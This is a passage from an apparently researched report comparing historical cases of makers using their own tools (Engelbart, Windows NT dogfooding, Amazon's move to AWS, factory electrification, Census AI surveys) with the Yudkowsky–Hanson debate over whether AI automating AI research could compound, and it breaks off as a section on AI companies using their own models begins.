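When k is below 1, the total gain approaches g/(1 − k), which for the compiler is 20/(1 − 0.2) = 25. When k is 1, every round adds the same amount, and when k is above 1, each round adds more than the last. The table shows the total gain, as a percentage of the starting speed, when the first round adds 20%.

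| k | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 35% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 54% | 130% | 192% | 200% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 60% | 200% | 600% | None |
| 1.1 | 20% | 66% | 319% | 3,290% | None |

After three rounds, the totals for 0.9 and 1.1 are 54% and 66%, which would be hard to tell apart in real data. After 30 rounds, the total for 1.1 is about 17 times the total for 0.9. An AI company's first few gains from using its own models are therefore weak evidence of whether the gains will level off.

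The length of each round also matters. Thirty rounds take 90 years at three years each, roughly the length of Intel's processor generations, but seven and a half years at three months each, which is how long Forethought says it takes to train a new leading model.

In practice, k will change. It falls as people use up the easy improvements, and it can rise as the tool takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky argued that an AI improving itself would either stall or take off, because its progress would stay moderate only if returns diminished at just the right rate. But growth can also be steady when the feedback loop is too weak to sustain it alone, provided that people and money keep arriving from outside, as they did in the chip industry.

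### Computers that help design computers

One reader of the debate argued that chip design was already recursive, since engineers used computers to design the next ones. Yudkowsky began his reply, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), with the example of a person who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays $500 a year. If the person spends the interest, their annual income rises to $100,500 and stays there, but if they keep using the interest to buy more bonds, it compounds. Like the bond whose interest is spent, a better tool may give one lasting gain without leading to further gains.

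Yudkowsky suggested telling the two apart by changing the tool and seeing how much the rate of progress changes. In 2008, he imagined Intel's engineers either being limited to computers from 1998 or receiving sealed ones from 2018. He guessed that computing power, which was doubling every 18 months, would take 19 months to double with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones. He thought salaries and factories limited Intel much more than computers did.

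A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could connect many old machines for only a small part of its income. He acknowledged that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

His guess about the old computers looks too low. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows about a hundredfold in ten years, so Intel would have needed about a hundred times as many machines to run the same simulations. If design computers had taken 1% of its income before, they would now take all of it. Intel could run fewer simulations, but then it would miss more mistakes. The guess about computers from 2018 is more plausible, because engineers and factories would still need their usual time even once simulation became nearly instant. Taking away a tool can therefore slow work down far more than improving it speeds work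 up, so engineers' dependence on their computers is not evidence of a strong loop.

Yudkowsky then imagined that the researchers themselves were programs running on the chips they designed. They still need 18 months of thinking to double the speed of the chips. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months of ordinary time, and the one after that takes four and a half. The total,

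18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + …,

approaches 36 months, however many doublings there are. Yudkowsky pointed out that physical limits would stop this, and he did not offer it as a forecast. It shows what changes when a faster tool speeds up all the work instead of part of it.

Hanson objected that the model left out things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include. Also, in some loops each kind of growth encourages the next but growth doesn't accelerate, and it was still an open question whether AI research would be one of them. Yudkowsky agreed that such a loop could stall, but said that Engelbart's loop had been weak because he "wasn't running on his own chips".

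### Comparing the two arguments

Engelbart's failure can't settle the debate, since both arguments predict it. They differ in what they expect from an AI that can do research.

| | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from each round | Small for a team that works alone, because it lacks other people's insights | Small while human brains do the inventing, but possibly very large for an AI that improves its own thinking |
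| Share of the work inside the loop | Small, because a firm depends on suppliers and users | Tiny for Engelbart, but potentially almost all of it for an AI |
| Leakage to competitors | Large enough to keep rivals close | Large among scientists who share their work, but smaller between AI projects with different values |

The earlier cases mostly support Hanson on leakage, since competitors could usually get the same tools. But leakage reduces a company's lead without necessarily slowing the field. When a rival copies a tool, more of the field's work benefits from it. The argument for short AI timelines depends on AI research as a whole speeding up, which could happen even if no company pulled ahead.

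Yudkowsky's figures for the gain from each human tool were probably too low. FORTRAN's customers estimated that it alone cut the time and cost of programming by at least half. But that was a one-time gain, so it fits his comparison with a single bond better than it fits his guess of 10%.

AI could differ most from the earlier tools in how much of the work falls inside the loop. By the formula from the first section, a tool that does 99% of the work can make the whole process up to 100 times as fast. Hanson's point about thousands of small insights would matter less if millions of copies of AI models could supply most of those insights by using and testing the tools, and more if the insights had to come from customers or from slow experiments in the physical world.

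Yudkowsky revised parts of his case. He had once asked what would happen if computing power doubled every eighteen months and computers were doing the research. By 2008 he called that question "horrifyingly naive", because progress doesn't work so simply. He also took back a remark that human knowledge had grown exponentially, saying he was surer about the growth of physical resources. In 2013 he published a longer treatment, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Its abstract, which he posted under the title *New report*, identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind becomes when it works on improving minds, which is close to asking for the value of k.

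Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* asks a narrower version of the same question, whether AI systems that fully automate AI research could keep improving one another with a fixed amount of hardware. Sceptics expect the need to design and manufacture better hardware to limit this improvement. If they are right, factories would limit the loop in AI research much as they did in chip design.

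## Microsoft, Amazon and Google using their own products

Engelbart's laboratory used its own tools to work faster, whereas software companies use their own products at work, a practice called dogfooding, mainly to find faults. Microsoft's programmers were running Windows NT more than two years before it went on sale. But Amazon took four years to move its retail site's web servers to the cloud service it was selling, and another nine to stop using a competitor's databases.

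### Where the phrase came from

In the late 1980s Paul Maritz ran LAN Manager, Microsoft's software for connecting office computers. Novell dominated that market, and Maritz recalled in a podcast, reported by GeekWire, that LAN Manager had no customers. He emailed his team that, since they had no users, they would have to use the product themselves. Popik's *Eat your own dog food* dates the email to 1988 and gives its title as "Eating our own Dogfood". Brian Valentine, the test manager who received it, set up an internal server called "dogfood", and the name remained in use.

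Maritz traced the phrase to Jim Harris, who ran Microsoft's sales to computer manufacturers. Harris used to ask after presentations, "Yes, but will the dogs eat the dog food?" He may have been thinking of television adverts in which the actor Lorne Greene said he fed Alpo to his own dogs. Popik also collects rival accounts. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor traced the phrase to IBM in the 1970s, and *Newsweek* reported that colleagues credited Gordon Bell, formerly of Digital Equipment.

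Microsoft's staff began using LAN Manager because nobody else would use it. The argument about makers assumes that they see a tool's value sooner than customers do, and this case doesn't support that assumption.

By 2011, Microsoft routinely used unfinished versions of its own products. Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2011) explains that the Windows team installed unfinished versions of Windows on its own computers and on a busy file server, while the team behind Exchange, Microsoft's mail server, moved its own mail to an unfinished Exchange. The Windows team often used unfinished versions of Exchange too. When an unfinished Exchange exposed a fault in the unfinished Windows it ran on, the whole Windows division could lose its email until somebody found the cause.

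Colleagues did not always volunteer to try new software. In Microsoft's *Force-feeding the dogfood* (2005), a Windows 95 programmer recounts trying to get the rest of the team to use a new network protocol by putting useful debugging documents on a computer that people could reach only by installing the protocol.

### Building Windows NT on Windows NT

Windows NT was a new operating system that Microsoft wrote from scratch for desktop computers and servers. Lucovsky (2000), one of its architects, says in the talk *Windows* that coding began in February 1989 on an 18-month schedule and that the first version went on sale in July 1993, about three years late. The team first worked on OS/2, an operating system Microsoft had developed with IBM. Dave Cutler, who led the project, calls OS/2 "abysmal" in *Dave Cutler Talks NT, Cairo, and More* and recalls that the team couldn't wait to switch to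 NT.

Cutler made the switch to NT compulsory once the system was usable, according to jmmv.dev's *Windows NT peeking into the cradle* (2023), a review of G. Pascal Zachary's history of the project. Programmers whose own computers kept crashing had a strong reason to fix the faults.

*Programming Windows*, a history on the website Thurrott, dates the main steps. By March 1991 NT was running on the computers of team members and a small group elsewhere in Microsoft. That month it also reached the build lab, where a few engineers combined everyone's changes into a complete system. Microsoft was therefore using NT to build NT about two years after coding began. The early version accepted only typed commands. Graphics came later that year. Networking came in mid-August and let the team stop using LAN Manager, after which a crash on one of the servers affected everybody.

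Lucovsky describes the daily routine for the first version. Programmers could add changes to the shared source code at any time except during a four-hour period each day. In the morning part of that period, the build lab copied the source code and began assembling the system, which took about five hours on a computer with an Intel 486 processor. One or two mistakes usually interrupted the work, and engineers corrected them by hand. They then checked that the new system would start, and at 4 p.m. began running it under heavy load on about 100 machines. The team installed these daily versions on its own computers.

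As the number of changes grew, Cutler moved into the build lab to supervise. According to Microsoft's *It's on the whiteboard*, he had a twelve-foot-tall whiteboard mounted there. A programmer who had a change wrote down a name, the bug number, the part of the system affected and a contact number, then waited for Cutler to call.

Daily use was good at exposing crashes, because nobody on the team could avoid them, but less good at exposing problems the team didn't have. In 1991 Maritz asked NT's leaders whether he could store a spreadsheet on the system so that only Bill Gates could open it. He could not, and the team spent several more months adding security. The programmers shared their work all day, so they probably had little reason to notice the missing security.

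NT also had to run programs written for earlier versions of Windows. Late in the project, fixes for one program tended to cause problems in others. The team overcame this after a programmer wrote a tool that recorded each program's requests to the operating system. Early reviewers then complained that NT was too big and too slow. The team knew it was slow, but Cutler had chosen to put reliability first. Microsoft also employed 140 testers alongside NT's 200 programmers, so it never relied on staff use alone.

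### What the broken builds cost

Lucovsky estimated how much time the team spent repairing mistakes that had reached the shared source code.

| Version | Year | Programmers | Mistakes per day | Repair time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT 3.1 (the first) | 1993 | 200 | 1 | 20 minutes |
| NT 3.5 | 1994 | 300 | 1.6 | 41 minutes |
| NT 3.51 | 1995 | 450 | 2.5 | 1.2 hours |
| NT 4.0 | 1996 | 800 | 6.6 | 3.8 hours |
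| Windows 2000 | 1999 | 1,400 | 15.3 | 10.2 hours |

The figures are based on round numbers. For Windows 2000, Lucovsky assumed that each programmer let through four such mistakes a year and that each repair took 40 minutes. With 1,400 programmers, that gives the 15.3 mistakes a day (1,400 × 4 ÷ 365). The team on the first version would have lost about 4% of an eight-hour day if everyone had stopped work during repairs, but in practice most people could carry on. By Windows 2000, a single mistake could hold up 5,000 people, and each day's repairs took longer than a working day.

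Most of this delay came from everyone sharing one version of the source code. Microsoft would have suffered much of it even if its programmers had written Windows on another company's operating system. The programmers also lost time when their own computers and servers crashed, but Lucovsky gives no figure for that.

Microsoft's remedy was to let each team work on its own copy of the code and merge its changes later. It also adopted a new system for storing source code, which cut the daily update of a programmer's computer from two hours to five minutes. If programmers had been waiting for those updates, that saved them nearly a quarter of the working day. Running Windows instead of OS/2 on their own computers had not given them a comparable benefit, and they still wrote and corrected the code themselves.

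New versions also didn't arrive faster, so there is no sign of a feedback loop. The gaps between the five releases were 14, 8, 14 and 41 months, while the number of programmers rose sevenfold. Windows 2000 was a far larger product, with 29 million lines of code against 6 million for the first version, so the last gap doesn't mean that dogfooding slowed the team down.

### The Unix managers at Digital Equipment

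Six of the first seven members of the Windows NT team came from Digital Equipment, a computer maker where some managers avoided the products they were responsible for. In *Eating Your Own Dogfood*, maddog recalls that the managers of Digital's version of Unix had Microsoft Windows on their desks and often used VMS, an older Digital operating system, for serious editing. One senior manager admitted to hating Unix and stayed in the job for the money. Others had moved from VMS projects and kept the tools they knew.

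Digital's engineers, by contrast, were cautious because they didn't trust their product with their own work. The company sold customers a complicated new file system but had never put it on any of its engineers' working machines. When maddog asked why, the answer was, "What if the file system lost data?"

In another case, Digital was about to send customers a trial version of its installation software. Before it went out, maddog tried to install it inside the company and found on that single attempt that the program could not possibly run to the end. The engineer had tested it, then made "one little change".

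This is one employee's recollection, without dates or numbers, and maddog was arguing for dogfooding. Other groups at Digital may have behaved differently. The recollection is still useful because companies rarely advertise that their staff prefer a competitor's product.

### Amazon's shop

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out storage, computers and databases over the internet. It launched its storage service, S3, in March 2006 and began a private trial of its computer rental service, EC2, that August.

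Amazon always considered AWS a business of its own, according to a statement by Werner Vogels, its chief technology officer, that Willison (2011) reproduces. Vogels called the popular story that Amazon created AWS to sell computers its shop didn't need outside the holiday season a myth. He said AWS would have used up that spare capacity within two months of its launch. *amazon.com's Journey to the Cloud* (Rauser, 2011) likewise describes the shop as a customer of AWS.

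Amazon's shop first used AWS for small jobs. Its pages included information from the film database IMDb, and Amazon's web servers had to run some of IMDb's code to display it. Engineers changed this so that IMDb stored finished pieces of web page in S3 and the shop fetched them. Later, two people had two months to build a system that monitored the website from outside, and they used as many AWS services as they could.

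Amazon moved the web servers for amazon.com to AWS on 10 November 2010, more than four years after the trial of EC2 began. Jenkins explains in *amazon.com's Journey to the Cloud* that Amazon had needed to own enough servers for its busiest moments, which left 39% of the capacity idle in a typical week and 76% over the whole of November. On AWS it could add or remove servers one at a time. The databases behind the website stayed in Amazon's own data centres.

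Rauser reports that outages caused by software changes had fallen by 75% since 2006. Most of that period was before the web servers moved, so other improvements must have contributed.

Some of Amazon's systems were not worth moving to the cloud. In Computerworld's *Even Amazon.com doesn't exclusively use the cloud*, Vogels says that Amazon had designed parts of its website around particular hardware and had tuned others so carefully that moving them would bring no direct benefit.

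The databases took longest to move. Amazon's shop ran on software from Oracle, which competed with AWS's own databases. By November 2011 engineers had copied 670 million old orders into S3, which Rauser presented as preparation for moving to AWS databases. The consumer business switched off its last Oracle database almost eight years later, in October 2019. Barr reports in *Amazon Completes Migration of 75PB* that more than 100 teams had moved 75 petabytes (75 million gigabytes) out of nearly 7,500 databases. Even then, some programs bought from other companies stayed on Oracle because they depended on it.

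Amazon's switch from Oracle had risks. CRN's *Amazon's Fulfillment Unit Flips The Off Switch On Oracle Database* describes an internal report that attributed slowdowns and outages on Prime Day in 2018, one of the company's biggest sales events, to the switch. The outages delayed deliveries for thousands of customers.

It also saved a lot of labour. Barr, whose job was to promote AWS, reports that the cost of the databases fell by more than 60% and the work of administering them by 70%. AWS says that the time one team's engineers spent adjusting and testing databases before a big sales event fell from up to two weeks to a few hours.

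But these administrators ran databases for Amazon's store and did not develop AWS. If they had done 5% of the work of Amazon's software staff (a hypothetical figure), a 70% saving would have freed 3.5% of the staff's time. Amazon trained its Oracle administrators to advise its own teams and AWS customers on migrations, so some of the freed time went into selling AWS.

### LinkedIn's paused move

Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016 for more than $26 billion. In 2019 it said LinkedIn would close its data centres and move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. DCD's *LinkedIn pauses plans to close data centers and move to Microsoft Azure* reports that LinkedIn's chief technology officer, Raghu Hiremagalur, told staff in June 2022 that the migration was on hold.

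His memo gave growing demand as the reason. Azure had so many outside customers that Microsoft preferred to give them the capacity, since using it internally would have cost the company sales. LinkedIn had also wanted to use its own software tools instead of Azure's, which made the move harder.

LinkedIn ran 100 of its employee applications on Azure, but it kept the social network itself in its own data centres and began building another data centre. It is not an ideal test of how companies use products they make, because it had never made Azure and had built its systems before Microsoft bought it. A subsidiary can be more like an ordinary customer than like the part of the company that makes the tool.

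### Google's internal systems

Borg is Google's internal system for assigning jobs to machines. John Wilkes, who works on Borg, says in the GCP Podcast episode *Borg and Kubernetes with John Wilkes* that nearly everything at Google runs on it, including nearly all Google Cloud products.

Google used the lessons from Borg, which it did not sell, to develop Kubernetes, a free program for the same purpose, along with a paid service for running it (Kubernetes, 2015). In *The importance of 'dogfooding' in the cloud*, Mytton describes this kind of arrangement as one degree of dogfooding, in which the company and its customers use the same underlying technology in different forms. Google's search engine and its cloud share infrastructure, although its programmers mostly don't work with the products that customers buy.

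A Google manager told The Next Platform that many of the company's developers were choosing Kubernetes for new applications, but that moving Gmail or search to it was not practical. The change seems to have been limited, since The Pixel Pioneers' *Inside Google's Engineering Culture* (2025) reports that Google still built new and existing projects on its internal systems by default. Some staff disagreed with this default, but building internal products on Google Cloud could be painful.

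*Google IT adopting Google Cloud services* (Arida and Tishbi, 2024) describes how Google's own IT department began moving the company's office systems to Google Cloud in 2016. The department listed what each application needed and told the cloud developers about anything that was missing, which led to more than 110 new features over the years. It moved dozens of applications in two years, but as the first large user of many features it also had to put up with poor performance. It still needs its older data centres for some work.

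Google's chip designers first kept their design software on internal systems and sent some of the computing to Google Cloud. This left them with two desktops each and long waits for data to move between them. *Google chip design team benefits from move to Google Cloud* (Levy and Ayodele, 2023) reports that the team then moved completely to the cloud, with help from a group that moves other parts of the company there. The wait for new specialised computers fell from six months to a few days. The number of jobs the team ran each day then rose by 170% in a year.

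This is the closest any of these companies came to a feedback loop, because the team designs chips that Google installs in its cloud. Levy and Ayodele say that the design process became shorter but don't say by how much. Much of the extra computing went into finding mistakes, which improves a chip but doesn't necessarily get it finished sooner. The intervals between Google's TPU designs did not shorten from 2020 to 2022.

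### Why makers stayed on older systems

The cost of moving explains more of these delays than ignorance or dislike of the product. If a company spends $100 million a year on a set of databases, and its own product would cut that by 60%, about the saving Barr reports, a move that costs $150 million pays for itself in two and a half years. If the old system is so well tuned that the saving is only 5%, the same move takes 30 years to pay for itself.

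A startup founded in 2007 had no existing systems to move, so it could have run its whole business on AWS from the first day, three years before Amazon moved its web servers. A maker's size and history can make it slower than a small customer to adopt its own product. AT&T had a similar problem with its manual exchanges, and independent telephone companies opened automatic ones before it did.

The NT team's situation was more like the startup's, because it had to replace the operating system on only a few hundred computers and disliked the old one. Digital's managers also had few computers to change, but they preferred their existing systems. Even when switching is easy, staff may not adopt their company's new product if a rival product or the company's previous one suits them better.

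Very large firms have some needs that come from their scale. Google had built Borg to run its own services on a huge fleet of machines, but designed Kubernetes to make other people's software easy to run. Arida and Tishbi warn against taking this too far. Google's staff had long believed that the company needed features no other business did, but the two found that this was mostly wrong for its office systems.

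### What dogfooding is evidence for

A company can benefit from dogfooding even when the practice slows its staff down. Suppose a fault in a new mail server stops 2,000 employees from working for an hour. The company loses 2,000 hours, but if the fault had reached customers with 200,000 users, they would have lost 200,000 hours. The company might sensibly accept its loss. An outsider who heard only that all its staff used the new server could wrongly conclude that it had made them more productive.

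Staff use also helps with sales. Popik quotes a July 1997 CNET report that Netscape, which made an early web browser, planned to use its own software to share information with other companies. CNET presented dogfooding as essential to marketing technology. IBM had a similar motive when it required the SWIFT team to use its System/7.

Using one's own products has known weaknesses, even as a way to find faults. Employees know things about the product that customers don't, get used to working around its problems, and may assume somebody else has reported them. Microsoft's chief information officer said in 2008 that staff had always upgraded from a test version. They had therefore never tried replacing one finished version with the next, which is what customers do.

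Researchers could measure how well dogfooding works by comparing similar products that a company's staff had and had not used, and counting the faults that customers found in each. The accounts from Microsoft and Digital don't allow that comparison. GeekWire credits dogfooding with part of Microsoft's eventual victory over Novell, but gives no way to separate its effect from that of everything else Microsoft did. Lucovsky's figures come closest to a measurement, but they cover the time spent on repairs, not the faults that customers avoided because staff used the product first.

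Dogfooding, including AI companies' in-house trials of coding agents, is therefore good evidence that a maker tries its product early, but weak evidence that the product saves labour. Microsoft's programmers kept using NT after its release, but no figures show that they spent fewer hours on their work. Amazon's databases did save labour, but its retail business didn't finish adopting them until thirteen years after AWS launched.

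## Which industries adopt first: evidence beyond single cases

Because of selection bias, we can't tell from well-known cases such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google how common early self-use is. Government surveys that cover many industries are better evidence because they count slow adopters as well as fast ones. Electric motors, computers and AI suit this kind of comparison because almost every industry could use them, including the one that made them. We can therefore ask where the makers ranked among all adopters.

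### Electric motors

In a typical factory before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Factories first used electricity to drive machinery in about 1883, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

Fenichel (1966), in *Growth and Diffusion of Power in Manufacturing, 1838–1919*, used census returns to work out how each industry powered its machines. The table shows the share of each industry's power capacity that ran on purchased electricity. The last column adds steam turbines, which factories used to generate electricity for their own motors.

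| Industry | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1919, with turbines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing and publishing | 31.9% | 68.2% | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| Clothing | 18.2% | 38.1% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| Electrical machinery | 11.7% | 30.8% | 53.0% | 83.0% |
| Other machinery | 3.5% | 22.0% | 59.0% | 66.4% |
| All manufacturing | 1.8% | 9.4% | 31.8% | 42.7% |

Makers of electrical machinery ranked third of 19 industry groups in 1899 and 1909, behind printers and clothing manufacturers. In 1919 they ranked sixth by purchased electricity, but tied with printers for first if we also count turbines.

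Purchased electricity is an incomplete measure of how much electricity an industry used. Atack and Bateman's figures in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* imply that factories generated the current for 64% of their motor capacity themselves in 1909. Electrical machinery makers built generators, so they probably produced more of their own electricity than print shops did, and they may have ranked higher in the earlier years than their purchases suggest.

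By 1889, printing and publishing already had more than a quarter of the motor capacity in American factories, even though printers didn't make motors. Devine explains that motors suited printing, clothing and textile firms, which needed cleanliness, steady speed and easy control. Electricity was also usually cheaper than steam for firms that needed only a little power, because small steam engines wasted fuel.

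Builders of other machinery also cut and assembled metal parts, so comparing electrical machinery makers with them is a fairer way to find out what making motors contributed. If the other builders' share grew steadily after 1899, it reached 11.7% in 1903 or 1904, four or five years after the motor makers. Manufacturing as a whole reached that level in about 1910, so a comparison with all industries would make the motor makers' lead look more than twice as long.

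Even the shorter lead may not be entirely due to making motors. Between 1899 and 1909, total power capacity nearly quadrupled in electrical machinery factories and slightly more than doubled in other machinery factories. A young, fast-growing industry bought much of its equipment when motors were already available and had fewer old steam engines to replace.

One motor maker, General Electric, did lead in working out how to use motors. Most early adopters replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the long shafts, which turned all day however few machines were in use. At General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, 43 motors each turned a shorter shaft for one group of machines, so workers could stop one group while the others ran. Devine thinks this was probably the first large installation of "group drive". The workshops covered nearly twelve acres, and the managers said no other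 arrangement would have been economical.

A trade journal described the Schenectady system in February 1892. The following year, a General Electric salesman proposed group drive for a textile mill in South Carolina, and the owners accepted, although it was the most expensive bid. General Electric used the method first, but had a strong incentive to pass it on to customers quickly.

### Paul David on the dynamo

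Measured by power capacity, electricity drove less than 5% of factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. The economic historian Paul David, who drew a parallel between the dynamo (an electric generator) and the computer, studied why this took so long. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains the delay.

A motor saved little money if the owner changed nothing else in the factory. Devine reports that group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving was at most 0.75% of total cost.

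Unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor, offered much more. Manufacturers could remove the shafts and arrange machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could move materials through the cleared space. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised reports that output often rose by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. But unit drive needed five to seven times as much total motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor had to handle only the group's average load plus a margin.

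To get the full benefit of the new motors, a company also had to redesign its factory, preferably as a single-storey building. David and Wright argue that redesigning was unprofitable while the old factory still worked, and that old equipment limited what a company could do with new motors installed beside it. AT&T faced a similar problem when it considered replacing its operators.

Electricity from utilities also became much cheaper in real terms only from about 1914 to 1917, after the utilities had built large power stations and regional networks. Political changes helped by largely freeing utilities from regulation by town governments and letting them raise more capital. In the 1920s, when conditions favoured investment, many firms built new factories designed for electricity.

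American manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. It then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. The gain therefore extended beyond the makers of electrical equipment, and it came almost forty years after the first electric motor was installed in a factory.

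David and Wright attribute only part of it to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective, and fewer workers left their jobs. Evidence from individual factories suggests that electricity helped. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, found that North Carolina manufacturers that electrified between 1905 and 1926 increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not. The effects on their workers were mixed.

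These statistics are weak evidence of how much human work the motors replaced, because a factory could run entirely on electricity and still do most of its work by hand. Electrical machinery and printing were among the earliest industries to electrify, but in 1939 they had 397 and 238 horsepower of total power capacity per 100 factory workers, compared with 642 in manufacturing as a whole (U.S. Census Bureau, *Power Equipment and Energy Consumption*, 1942).

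*Differences in Degree of Mechanization* (Jerome, 1934) traced the differences between industries mainly to the materials they worked with. Blast furnaces had 47 horsepower per worker in 1925, while industries making small, varied goods such as watches and hats had less than one. Machine tool builders, who supplied other firms with the means to mechanise, ranked only in the middle.

### Computers

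*General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares the spread of computers with that of electricity. For 62 sectors of the American economy, it calculates the value of computers and software as a share of firms' buildings and equipment. The share reached about 1% in the median sector in 1971. By 1975 it was above 5% in six sectors, but some others made little use of computers until after 1985.

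Electricity spread faster and more evenly than computers. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that computer prices fell so quickly that many firms were better off waiting. A manufacturer that expects a $100,000 computer to cost $50,000 in two years may reasonably wait, even if the computer would already be useful. The computer's maker has less reason to wait because it can use each new model as it appears, though keeping one may still mean losing a sale.

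Sectors that adopted computers early tended to stay ahead, as did industries that adopted electricity early. A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. For computers in the 62 sectors, the correlation from one decade to the next ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 between 1961 and 2001. For electricity in 15 manufacturing industries, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.92 between 1889 and 1939.

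Such a stable order probably reflects lasting differences in the work each sector does. A lead that came only from having the tool first should shrink as customers catch up. Also, only a few of the sectors made the tool, so most of the differences must have had other causes.

Jovanovic and Rousseau report the 62 sectors only as percentiles, so their results don't show whether computer and chip makers were ahead of banks and insurers. Even a ranking of named sectors by computers' share of capital could mislead. Suppose a bank owns $10 million of computers and $90 million of buildings, while a chipmaker owns $50 million of computers and $1.95 billion of factories and machinery. Computers make up 10% of the bank's capital and 2.5% of the chipmaker's, although the chipmaker's computers are worth five times as much.

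Government was among the earliest customers for computers. The Census Bureau took the first UNIVAC, one of the first computers sold commercially, in 1951. IBM began using computers to document its own computer designs only in the late 1950s. So a customer with a great deal of data to process could be using computers several years before a leading maker applied them to its design work. Documenting designs was just one of the jobs IBM could automate, however, so these dates don't prove that it was slower overall.

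### The Census Bureau's AI survey

In September 2023 the US Census Bureau began asking a nationally representative sample of businesses about AI. The bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reports that 13.8% of businesses in the information sector used AI that autumn, compared with 3.8% of all businesses.

The survey originally asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple office tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau changed the question, which now covers a firm's use of AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives results for the period ending 3 May 2026.

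| Sector | Used AI in the past two weeks | Expected to use it within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | About 42% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | About 39% |
| Retail | About 14% | About 17% |
| All businesses | 19.8% | 20–23% |

The national figure has changed little since then. According to TechInformed, a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper puts it at just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

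Information businesses were 3.6 times as likely as the average business to use AI in 2023 and twice as likely in 2026, but their lead grew from 10 to 20 percentage points. The change in wording makes it hard to tell whether other sectors were catching up. In both years, most information businesses did not report using AI, so being in a sector close to the technology did not guarantee early adoption.

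Regulation does not explain the order of adoption very well. Banks and insurers are heavily regulated, yet finance was one of four sectors far ahead of the rest in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which ranks sectors nationally using Census data collected between November 2025 and February 2026. The other three were information, professional services and education. Agriculture, transport and construction lagged, and manufacturing was in the lower half.

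Law firms belong to professional services, one of the four leading sectors. But that sector also includes accountants, engineers and custom software companies, so its average may hide slower adoption in law. Health care was not among the four. Licensing and privacy rules may have slowed adoption there, but much of health care is also physical work, and a sector average can't separate the two effects.

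The survey also measures whether firms use AI, not how much work they automate with it. A law firm that asks a model to improve one advertisement counts the same as one that uses it to draft every contract. Rules that require a qualified lawyer to take responsibility for contracts would hardly affect the first firm, but could limit how much labour the second saves.

AI adoption looks higher when surveys count people instead of businesses. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals in another survey said they used generative AI for work. Part of the gap comes from firm size. In the Census survey, 37% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. If one firm with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees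 each do not, only 10% of the firms have adopted it, but that firm employs 92% of the workers. Some people may also use AI at work without their employer reporting it.

### The maker or the kind of work

High AI use in the information sector is weak evidence about AI companies. The sector includes newspapers, broadcasters, film studios and telephone companies as well as software publishers, and the published rate gives a small newspaper as much weight as a large software company. If the sector had 100,000 businesses and 50 of them trained AI models, those 50 would contribute 0.05 percentage points of the 39.7% even if they all used AI.

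Data on how customers use AI models do not show how much of an industry's work AI does. If 40% of a model's use were programming, that would suggest that programmers find it helpful or were quick to try it, but AI might still do only 5% of all programming. Such data also do not show whether the company that trained the model used it earlier than its customers did.

The figures for electric motors are more informative because they allow a comparison between motor makers and firms that did similar work. They suggest that the makers were a few years ahead, though printers, who made no motors, were further ahead in using purchased power. They also suggest that how early an industry adopts depends heavily on the kind of work it does. On that evidence, programming and other computer work would be early candidates for AI in any industry.

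For AI, the matching comparison is between programmers at AI companies and programmers at banks. A Census Bureau supplement provides some of the data needed by asking about 15 business functions, including information technology and research and development. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) examines AI use by firm, function and worker task. Such breakdowns can separate research from marketing, for example, but isolating the effect of making AI would also require data that distinguish AI companies from other information businesses.

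Comparing the same industry across regions can also show how wages affect adoption. Jerome did this for 12 industries in leading northern and southern states in 1927, measuring each state's wages and power per worker against the industry's national average. In three-quarters of the cases where wages were below average, power per worker was too. Jerome cautioned that some other difference between North and South might be responsible. If wages were the cause, the high salaries of AI researchers would give their employers a reason to automate research early, even if they had to buy the AI from someone else.

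## AI companies using their own models

AI companies pay high salaries for work that their own products can partly do. Anthropic's engineers started using an AI programming agent within days of getting a usable version, and customers got the same agent a few months later. By late 2026, AI did much more of some kinds of research work than others, and an outside assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

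### Claude Code

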